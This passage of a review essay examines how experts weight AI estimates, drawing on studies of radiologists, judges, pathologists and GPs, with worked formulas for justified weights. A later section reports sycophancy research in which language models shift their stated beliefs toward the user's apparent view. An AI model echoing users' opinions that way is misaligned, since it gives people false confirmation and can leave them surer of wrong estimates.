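The evidence from radiology is stronger because researchers have estimated how much the AI's output should have changed each judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The team first released its results in 2023 and has since revised the paper.

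The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probabilities for various diseases, both or neither. The AI was an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. The radiologists gave a probability for each disease and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, which is a good standard but doesn't prove what the patients had.

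On its own, the AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its probabilities brought the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's on average, but did not significantly improve their agreement with the specialists. Clinical history improved that agreement, reducing the average error by 4%.

To find out why the AI hadn't helped, the researchers looked at cases that the same radiologist had judged both with and without it. They either left at least two weeks between the readings or showed the AI's output only at the second one, so that an earlier AI figure would not affect the unaided estimate. They then fitted this formula:

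log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. A radiologist who used both sources perfectly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*.

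Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of disease, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the patient has the disease as if the patient does not. Combining the two correctly would raise the probability to 63%. With the estimated values, it rises only to about 40%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. Open distrust of the AI does not seem to explain it, since only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. The value of 0.26 applies to the logarithm of the evidence, so it cannot be compared directly with the weights on advice in the forecasting study.

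The radiologists also ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. By itself, that is evidence for the disease. But a radiologist who has examined the same X-ray and reached 60% has already taken account of whatever looked suspicious in it. If a good system gave only 30% for the same image, that may be a reason to go below 60%. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists treated the AI's probability as if it were independent evidence, so this radiologist would go above 60%.

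Ignoring the overlap can explain why the AI sometimes makes experts' answers worse, which underweighting alone cannot. Agarwal and colleagues show that people who only give the AI too little weight should still benefit from it, because they move in the right direction but not far enough. People who ignore the overlap can move in the wrong direction. In the experiment, the AI improved the radiologists' answers when it was confident that a disease was absent, and made them worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. These effects roughly cancelled out.

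Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore be risky, because those who still ignored the overlap would move further in the wrong direction in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources properly, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output.

The exact values depend on the formula, which the researchers had not preregistered. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested a similar formula on 377 US residents. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the process behind an AI's recommendations.) Participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers. They changed their answers most when the recommendation contradicted a confident first judgment,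 whereas the formula implies larger changes for people who were unsure. Two other models fitted the data better. But the participants were laypeople, and the AI told them only which answer was more likely, so the result may not apply to radiologists who see a probability.

Using AI can also change how experts use their own information. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable. With the AI, using the history moved them further from the correct assessment in those same cases. It is rational to rely somewhat less on the history when the AI has already supplied part of the answer. Still, an expert can apparently give an AI estimate too little weight and also neglect other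 evidence because of it.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyses the same 227 radiologists and 324 cases and finds a slightly more favourable picture of the AI's benefits. He converted the probabilities into yes-or-no answers and counted how many were correct across fifteen findings, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on two broad categories of disease. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so errors fell by about one in twenty. For 35 of the radiologists, the AI appeared only on their second reading of a case, so some of their gain could come from having another look.

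Martin mainly asked which radiologists benefit from the AI. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those who were more accurate without the AI gained less from it, by about 0.7 percentage points per standard deviation of unaided accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy better gained more, by about 0.5 points per standard deviation. These are correlations, and they were weaker in some subsets of the data.

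The reanalysis does not re-estimate the weights, so it neither confirms nor weakens the finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The result on confidence is consistent with the idea that overconfident experts use advice poorly. But Martin's measure penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence, so it does not show that overconfidence was the problem.

Experts may also change their behaviour as they get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined an AI system for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, in routine clinical use. Radiologists' disagreement with the system fell sharply and then levelled off. They may have learned when to rely on it or begun to accept its output too readily, and the data fit both explanations.

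### Judges and risk scores

Courts offer a longer record of experts working with machine predictions. Many American judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that such scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing score fell over time.

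The best test is the first randomised field trial, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not wrongly detain or wrongly release people at significantly different rates from judges who saw no score.

People who think experts underuse machines could cite a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, also covered in the review. They estimated that following a machine-learning algorithm's bail recommendations could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. But courts mostly use simpler and less accurate scores. For pairs of defendants in which only one went on to miss court or reoffend, the pretrial scores in one review rated that defendant as riskier just 64% to 73% of the time. The equivalent figure for the radiologists' AI was 85%. In another study,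 the score used in the field trial had a higher error rate than the judges working alone, so judges may be right to ignore scores like it.

Rates of following and overriding are also a poor measure of how far a score moved the judge's own estimate. Suppose a judge detains anyone with more than a 50% risk of missing court. The judge thinks a defendant's risk is 20%, sees a score that implies 60%, and moves to 45%. That is 25 of the 40 points between the judge's first estimate and the score, a weight of about 0.63, but the judge still releases the defendant, and the court records an override. Another judge with the same threshold starts at 49%, sees the same score and moves to 51%. The weight is only about 0.18, but this judge detains the defendant, and the court records a decision to follow the score.

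A high rate of judges following the score can mislead in the same way. If judges would have agreed with the score in 65% of cases without seeing it, a rate of 70% means the score changed few decisions. Judges also consider factors other than risk, especially in sentencing, where retribution and deterrence matter, so a judge might accept the estimated risk and still reject the recommended sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that researchers normally see only a judge's decision and cannot infer the judge's estimate of the risk from it.

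The court evidence therefore supports the claim that machine predictions have changed few outcomes, but it doesn't show that they have had little effect on judges' numerical estimates. To measure that effect, researchers would need the judges' own probability estimates as well as their decisions.

### Whether the "AI" label matters

The national security professionals discounted advice about equally whether it seemed to come from an algorithm or from people. This suggests that their reluctance was mostly toward advice in general. Another experiment by Logg and colleagues, with laypeople, is consistent with this. When participants had to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

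Medical evidence on the effect of an AI label is mixed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy whether or not it had the AI label. Other research has found that people penalise a machine more heavily than a human expert for the same rate of errors, so the label may start to matter once users have seen mistakes.

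A more recent comparison uses the kinds of AI that people now encounter at work. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager as part of a university course assignment. Each participant forecast a number, such as applications for a municipal grant, then saw a recommendation and made a final forecast. The recommendation supposedly came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had chosen all the numbers in advance.

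The average weight on advice was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. When the researchers instead pooled all the forecasts and found the single weight that best fitted each source, the city's AI had the highest weight, at 0.65, and the other two had 0.55. This method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. The 95% confidence intervals for the pooled weights were wide and overlapped heavily, running from 0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI and from 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert.

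These results are not good evidence that the label mattered. They also don't rule out a real difference, because every participant saw the sources in the same order and with different forecasting tasks. The participants were not experienced city managers, so the study provides little evidence about how professionals would react.

In a later part of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Some tried and ran out of time, but 20 of the 69 saw no recommendation in the ten rounds that required a code. A busy expert may likewise give an AI estimate no weight because opening it is too much trouble.

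## When moving toward an AI estimate is an error

On a third view, experts do move toward AI estimates, but much of that movement is a reasonable use of information. Without a standard for how far an expert should move, this view could excuse any amount of movement. Researchers can test it by working out that standard and comparing it with how far the expert actually moved.

### Calculating the justified weight

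Suppose the official and the AI system both estimate a programme's cost. Neither estimate runs high or low on average, and their errors are unrelated. Let E be the official's error variance, which is the square of the official's typical error, and let A be the AI's. If the official gives the AI estimate a weight of *w*, the error variance of the final estimate is

(1 − *w*)² × E + *w*² × A

Raising *w* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when (1 − *w*) × E equals *w* × A, which gives

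justified weight = E ÷ (E + A)

If the official's typical error is 20 million dollars and the AI's is 10 million, the variances are 400 and 100, and the justified weight on the AI's estimate is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. If the errors are swapped, the weight is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2. Because the formula squares the errors, a source that is twice as accurate gets four times the weight. If the AI's typical error were 200 million and the official's were 20 million, the justified weight would be only about 0.01. The justified weight on a random number is still 0.

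Using the wrong weight often does little harm. In the case where the AI is better, the justified weight of 0.8 would reduce the official's typical error from 20 million to 8.9 million, and a weight of 0.4 would still reduce it to 12.6 million. In the case where the official is better, 0.4 is twice the justified weight, and the official's error is 10 million, the same as it would be without the AI. For any pair of errors, a weight above 0 but below twice the justified weight makes the expert more accurate, so an expert can move too far toward an AI estimate and still benefit from having seen it.

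### When the errors overlap

Errors are often related. The official and the AI system may both have relied on the same outdated survey of insulation prices, in which case both estimates will be too low. The formula then needs another term, C, which is the correlation between the errors multiplied by the two typical errors:

justified weight = (E − C) ÷ (E + A − 2C)

With a correlation of 0.5 and typical errors of 20 and 10 million, C is 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100. If the AI is more accurate, the justified weight on its estimate rises from 0.8 to (400 − 100) ÷ (500 − 200) = 1, so the official should adopt its figure. If the official is more accurate, the weight falls from 0.2 to (100 − 100) ÷ (500 − 200) = 0, so the official should ignore the AI. With these numbers, the worse estimate amounts to the better one plus extra error, and averaging the two would add part of that error to the better estimate.

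| Official's typical error | AI's typical error | Correlation of errors | Justified weight | A weight of 0.4 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 10 million | 0 | 0.8 | too low |
| 10 million | 20 million | 0 | 0.2 | too high |
| 20 million | 24.5 million | 0 | 0.4 | right |
| 20 million | 10 million | 0.5 | 1 | too low |
| 10 million | 20 million | 0.5 | 0 | too high |
| Any | Random number | 0 | 0 | too high |

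An observed weight of 0.4 may therefore be too high, too low or right. When the correlation is above 0.5, the justified weight in these examples is below 0 or above 1, so the official should move away from the AI's figure or past it. If the two sources are equally accurate, the justified weight is 0.5 whatever the correlation, although averaging them reduces the error less as the correlation rises.

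People who overlook the correlation between their own errors and the AI's can make their estimates less accurate by moving toward the AI's. Take the official with an error of 10 million and the AI with an error of 20 million. If the official assumes that the errors are independent and gives the AI a weight of 0.2, the typical error rises from 10 million to 10.6 million, even though the AI estimate is informative and its weight is modest. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists neglect overlapping evidence in this way.

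Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when this harm occurs. In their model, a person and an AI system draw on a common pool of sources, and overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person treats the AI's output as independent evidence. At low overlap, even a weak AI helps the person. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. At high overlap, letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better.

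The model also implies that a better AI does not necessarily overlap less with the expert, because the overlap stays roughly constant if the AI learns more from the same pool of sources. These results assume an idealised person who never learns to correct the mistake, so they show where to expect it but not how common it is.

### The same weight in every case

An expert sometimes has information that the AI system lacks, so the weight the expert should give the AI's estimate can change from one estimate to the next. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people adjust for this. Participants in an online experiment forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average the algorithm's forecast with their own, using a nearly constant weight whether or not they had valuable private information.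 They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had important information that it lacked, and too little when they didn't. This habit increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Suppose an AI system estimates that each of two programmes will cost 500 million, and an official estimates 800 million for each. The official has just learned that the cheapest contractor for the first programme has gone bankrupt, and that programme ends up costing 800 million. The official has no extra information about the second, which ends up costing 500 million. The best weight to give the AI's estimate was 0 for the first programme and 1 for the second. An official who gives it a weight of 0.5 both times estimates 650 million for each programme and is wrong by 150 million on each.

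The average weight in this example is 0.5, which is also the average of the two best weights. In a study that reported only averages, the official would appear to use AI estimates well. Similarly, even when the average weight looks too low, experts may have followed the AI too closely in some cases.

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which features the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's forecast only based on their private information, which reduced error by 34%. The official in the example would start from 500 million, add 300 million for the bankruptcy and leave the other estimate alone. This method is better here because the starting number is good, even though Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring arises from adjusting someone else's number.

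### When the AI repeats the user's own figure

The overlap between an expert and an AI system can also come from their conversation. Numbers in a prompt can anchor a language model, so an official who mentions an estimate of 400 million and asks for a second opinion may get an answer that partly reflects that figure.

Suppose the model would have estimated 1,000 million if it had not seen the official's figure of 400 million. If it gives that figure a weight of 0.4, it estimates 760 million instead. The official then gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.4 and arrives at 544 million. With the same weight on the model's original estimate, the official would have arrived at 640 million. The official also sees a gap of 360 million between the two estimates instead of 600 million, and may take the closer agreement as confirmation.

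The justified weight changes too. In the example where the official's typical error was 20 million and the AI's was 10 million, a model that mixes in 40% of the official's estimate still has a typical error of 10 million, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.8 with the official's. The justified weight on the AI's answer rises from 0.8 to 1.33, so the official should move past that answer by a third of the distance between the two estimates. Hardly anyone would do this, and the official couldn't calculate the right amount without knowing how much the prompt had affected the AI's answer.

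The effect of a number in a prompt depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the number. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, using questions such as how many fjords Norway has. Each model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor and then gave an estimate. The average anchoring index was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 in human studies. The full set of questions included some with plainly irrelevant numbers, and between 22% and 61% of the set met the researchers' threshold for anchoring, depending on the model. The researchers ignored the sign of the index on each question, so movements away from an anchor also raised the average. They had also chosen questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know.

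Models that reason before answering did best in that comparison, but they differed from the others in many ways besides reasoning. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) varied the amount of reasoning directly for some models. The study tested seven model versions, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six biases in management scenarios. Only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in people, and more reasoning did not reduce it. However, only five scenarios tested anchoring, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens of reasoning (roughly a paragraph) no matter how much Kraishan allowed.

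Newer models seem much better at distinguishing random numbers from credible ones. In late October 2026, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fifty factual questions. The anchors were either one and a half times the true value or two thirds of it. Some prompts attributed the anchor to an unrelated random generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

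| Model | Index, "random" number | Index, "reliable" number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the random numbers ran from −0.16 to 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from −0.07 to 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models may have been able to recall some of the answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recalled enough in a trial run that Jhang treated its results as descriptive only. But recall can't fully explain why the models' estimates didn't move toward the random numbers, because they moved almost halfway toward the same numbers when the prompt called them reliable. An official's professional estimate is more like a number described as reliable than a random one, so these results give little reassurance about repeated figures.

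An adaptation of the dice study also found a small response to an irrelevant number. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev 1.13.0, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text, between 30 September and 5 October 2026. Jev was told the total of two dice before it assessed a shoplifting case. Its average sentence was 6.25 months after a three and 6.55 months after a nine, a difference of 0.30 months. The difference among the junior lawyers in the original study was 2.53 months. Dividing each difference by the six-point gap between the dice totals gives an index of 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the lawyers.

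The comparison with people is loose because Jev could choose only between three and nine months, and its prompt did not present the total as the prosecutor's demand. Jev's sentences also fell slightly as the total rose from two to four, which anchoring would not predict.

Single results of this kind need caution because they can depend on how the test is designed. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an anchoring test on language models in 2,430 versions, varying features such as the model, the wording, the distance of the anchor and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. The model's confidence may explain some of this variation. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites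 a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when their answers are accurate. If so, repeated figures should distort a model's estimate of a new programme's cost more than its answer about a fact that appears often in its training data.

### Apparent confirmation and its effects

Anchoring studies put a number in the prompt, but a user's opinion can have a similar effect. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed belief follows the belief its user seems to hold. The researchers wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying the user's attitude from sceptical to convinced, and used other models to convert the belief expressed in each prompt and answer into a probability. A score of 20 means the model's answer moves about 20% as far as the user's attitude, measured in log-odds.

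In ordinary conversation, the August 2026 scores were 1 for Claude Fable 5, 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the scores rose to 19, 18 and 70. An official who asks for a draft report built around a cost of 400 million may therefore get less resistance than one who asks whether 400 million is right. However, the study measured beliefs about claims, not cost estimates. The scores also depend on how the prompts are written. Two models wrote them, and in conversation every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts from one writer than on prompts from the other.

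A model can be right to move toward its user's view. *BASIL* (2025), a method for assessing this behaviour, treats a user's stated belief as possible evidence. If the official's 400 million comes from real contractors' quotes, a model that takes it into account may give a better answer. But it would be a mistake for the official to then treat that answer as an independent second opinion, because that would count the quotes twice. Botas and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that contained new evidence, so their scores are a better guide to unjustified agreement than the indices for "reliable" numbers.

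Batista and Griffiths (2026) modeled how such agreement could affect a user in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A person in the model who reasons correctly from examples chosen to fit their hypothesis becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. The official could likewise become surer of the 400 million estimate while it stayed just as wrong.

Yet people seem to benefit from AI advice even when it favours their own view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning in various economic decisions, then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI or to decide without one. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, chatting brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together.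 In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

This is good evidence against assuming that a partly repeated figure is worse than no AI advice, since the experiment had a control group and covered 30 kinds of decision. It doesn't show that repetition is harmless, because the AI's advice did less to bring people's choices together when the researchers prompted it to agree more. Participants also indicated only a direction, so the experiment could not measure how much of a specific estimate the AI would repeat back to them.

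### Separating anchoring from learning

An expert's final estimate may resemble an AI estimate because both rest on the same evidence. Researchers have to shift the AI estimate at random to find out how much it changed the expert's estimate.

Suppose an AI system estimates that a finished programme cost 500 million. Researchers shift this figure, showing 480 million to one randomly chosen group of officials and 520 million to another. If the groups' own estimates average 456 and 472 million, the shift caused the 16 million difference. Dividing that by the 40 million between the two figures shown gives the weight officials placed on the figure they saw, which is 0.4.

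Another group should see no AI figure. If its estimates average 440 million, both figures raised estimates by about the amount a weight of 0.4 implies. If they average 456 million, the lower figure had no effect and the higher one produced the entire difference. Comparison with this group also shows whether seeing an AI figure makes experts more accurate.

The researchers also need to know the programmes' actual costs. They can then find the weight that would have brought the combined unaided and AI estimates closest to those costs, and compare it with the 0.4 that the officials used. This calculation accounts for any correlation between the errors, so the researchers don't have to assume that the two sources are independent. They could repeat the comparison for programmes about which the officials have private information to see whether the officials use a constant weight.

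The random shifts should be small, because they make the AI's figures less accurate and so reduce the weight an official is justified in giving them. If the official's typical error is 80 million and the AI's is 60 million, and the errors are independent, the justified weight is 0.64. Shifts of 100 million in either direction would cut it to 0.32, and an official who sensibly relied on the AI's real record would appear to be anchored. Shifts of 20 million would reduce it only to about 0.62, but detecting their smaller effect would take more participants.

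Officials who move too far toward an AI estimate may be anchored, or they may think the AI is more accurate than it is. Labels like those in Jhang's experiment can help separate these explanations. If another group is shown the same numbers but believes a random generator produced them, and its members still move toward the numbers, trust in the AI can't be the reason.

Earlier experiments on professionals used only parts of this design. The Polish property study had neither a control group that saw no price nor a true value for the flat, and the radiology experiment did not randomly shift the AI's probabilities.

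When a language model is tested on finished programmes, its training data may include their final costs, which would make it look more accurate than it would be for new programmes. The calculated weight for its estimates would then be too high, and officials who were rightly cautious would appear to neglect good advice.

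## Experiments in which experts saw AI figures

In experiments, experts move their estimates toward AI figures, and wrong figures often make their answers worse. It is less clear how much of that movement the AI caused. No experiment on professionals seems to have combined randomly shifted AI figures, a control group that sees no figure, and known true values, so each study leaves a different part of the question open.

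### Tumour cell estimates with a real AI system

Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. If the true percentage is too low for the test, a negative result may be false. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye. Their estimates for the same sample vary widely.

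In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants (25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff) to estimate the tumour cell percentage in 20 images of breast and bowel cancer tissue. Each person did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

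The AI was a working image-recognition model, so its mistakes were realistic. It was trained on only one of the study's three image collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The screen showed the model's percentage, the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its output. So an expert could change an estimate because of the percentage or because the marked cells showed something they had missed.

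The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted the assisted estimates:

assisted estimate = 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate + a constant

An expert who had estimated 60% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically settle about halfway between the two. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it, while the weight on the expert's own estimate was 0.50 with the countdown and 0.57 without it. A separate measure of reliance, averaged for each participant, was also higher with the countdown, at 0.54 compared with 0.48 (p = 0.017).

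The experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. Their average errors, in percentage points, were:

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

Across both conditions, the average error fell by about a sixth, from about 14.4 points to 12.0. The participants were also more confident in their answers with the AI, averaging 3.64 out of 5, compared with 3.30 alone.

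### Correct answers overturned and wrong ones fixed

An error of a few points matters most near a decision threshold. One kind of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, experts who had been correct when working alone switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29 others, they switched from the wrong side to the correct one, again matching the AI. The average error fell with assistance, but these switches introduced slightly more classification errors than they corrected.

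Both results can hold at once. Suppose the true percentage in one image is 28%, the expert's unaided estimate is 30% and the AI's is 18%. An expert who moves halfway to the AI's estimate ends up at 24%, which is only two points less accurate but on the wrong side of the threshold. In another image, the true percentage and the AI's estimate are both 60%, and the expert's unaided estimate is 80%. Moving halfway cuts the error from 20 points to 10 but doesn't change the classification, which was already correct. Across the two images, the average error falls from 11 points to 7, but the expert classifies one fewer image correctly.

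Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases, out of 560 judgments, as an automation bias rate of 7%. In many of those judgments the expert could not have made this mistake, because the AI estimate was on the correct side of the threshold or the expert's unaided estimate was already on the wrong side. Experts who were right on their own and then saw a wrong AI estimate must therefore have switched to a wrong answer more than 7% of the time.

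This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 cases each. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

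In an appendix, the researchers split the judgments by whether the AI's estimate or the expert's unaided one was closer to the truth. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. They therefore seem to have had some sense of when the AI was wrong, unlike the online participants in the demand-forecasting experiments, who gave an algorithm nearly the same weight every time.

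Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.30 weight as evidence that experts could not fully disregard poor advice. But nobody told the experts which AI estimates were poor, and moving toward a less accurate estimate can still improve their own. For example, if the truth is 40%, the expert's estimate is 45% and the AI's is 30%, a weight of 0.30 on the AI's estimate brings the expert to 40.5%.

The overall weight of 0.44 is also not clearly too high. The AI was closer to the truth in 297 judgments and the expert in 234, which suggests that the AI was about as accurate as a typical participant or slightly better. If their errors were unrelated, experts would be justified in giving the AI's estimate a weight of around one half.

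### What a second look can change

The experiment had no second unaided round. Participants saw the same images again after two weeks, so some of their changes may have come from looking at the images again rather than from the AI. This could affect the weights more than one might expect.

An expert whose first estimate was far too high would tend to move toward the AI's estimate when repeating the task, even without seeing it. The expert's second estimate would probably be closer to the truth, and the AI's estimate is also likely to be closer to the truth than an unusually bad guess.

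The size of this effect depends on how much of an expert's error carries over from one round to the next. The following figures assume that the experts and the AI are equally accurate, their errors are unrelated, and the images differ from one another by much more than the typical error. If no error carried over, the researchers' formula would give the hidden AI estimates a weight of about 0.5. But people often repeat their errors when they judge the same image again. If half of the error variance carried over, the hidden estimates would get a weight of about 0.25. Experts who then saw the AI's estimates would need to give them a real weight of only about 0.25 to produce the reported 0.44.

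Nobody knows how much error carried over in this study, so the true weight could be close to 0.44 or well below it. The same problem affects the comparisons within the study:

- The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown. Noisier first estimates leave more room for a second look to correct them, which could explain part of the rise from 0.41 to 0.48.
- The judgments in which the AI was closer to the truth include many in which the expert's first estimate was unusually bad. A second look would have corrected some of those anyway, so the weight of 0.74 is probably too high.
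- An expert who says 26% one day may say 24% two weeks later, so some of the 67 changed classifications would have happened without the AI.

The fall in average error is better evidence that the AI made a difference. A second look would not normally make estimates more accurate on average, although practice with the task might.

AI output can also prompt an expert to look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why radiology residents changed their mammogram ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing AI output. The changes were split fairly evenly among cases where the AI had flagged a finding the resident had missed, cases where the resident trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, and cases where the reason was something else or unclear. When residents changed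 only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who changes a rating after noticing a missed finding has been influenced by the AI, but this is not anchoring.

### General practitioners and cancer risk

An earlier experiment avoided the two-week gap by collecting both estimates in one sitting. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated how many of 100 similar people would have the disease. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. GPs who wanted to keep their first answer had to type it again, so that nobody would keep it just to save effort.

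The algorithm was QCancer, a statistical risk calculator available in British GPs' software. It is simpler than most of what people now call AI, but it produces the same kind of output, a probability for one patient. On average, the GPs' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points, and their final estimates differed by 6.4 points. The GPs gave the calculator's estimate a mean weight of 0.54, much more than the national security professionals gave to forecasts.

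Few of the GPs' answers were close to this average. Only 12% had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The GPs ignored the calculator in 29% of their answers and adopted its estimate exactly in 27%. The pathologists' average weight of 0.44 could also come from some people ignoring the AI and others copying it.

Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight was probably close to 1, and that even 0.54 was therefore too low. The calculator's developers had derived it from the records of 2.5 million patients. The descriptions contained only facts that the calculator could use, so the GPs had no private information to add. A GP with a real patient usually has such information and can also order more tests. The patients in the experiment were hypothetical, so no diagnoses were available to check whether the GPs or the calculator came closer to the truth.

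The weight may also be higher than in a GP surgery, because the GPs had volunteered for a study about algorithms and some may have felt uneasy about openly disagreeing with a validated calculator. But GPs don't normally write down an estimate first, and Pálfi and colleagues expect that without this step they would end up closer to the calculator. Half of the participants read how the calculator worked and how accurate it was, but this made no clear difference to how far they moved toward its figure.

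Most of the changes in the GPs' risk estimates did not change what they would do. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, a separate analysis of the same 157 GPs, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) found that the GPs' inclination to refer a patient changed 26% of the time after they saw the calculator's estimate, but their decision switched entirely only 3% of the time. A doctor's estimate of the risk can fall by ten points and still be high enough for a referral.

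### Deliberately wrong AI output

The pathologists' AI may have made its mistakes on images that experts also found hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which suggestions will be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

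The radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the correct category only 20% to 46% of the time, depending on their experience.

This is a very large drop, but it compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion. If the radiologists would have been right 80% of the time alone, the wrong suggestions caused the entire drop. If they would have been right 60% of the time, the correct suggestions account for 20 points of the gap by raising accuracy to 80%. *Automation Bias in Mammography* also can't show how far a number moves an expert, because the radiologists chose among categories.

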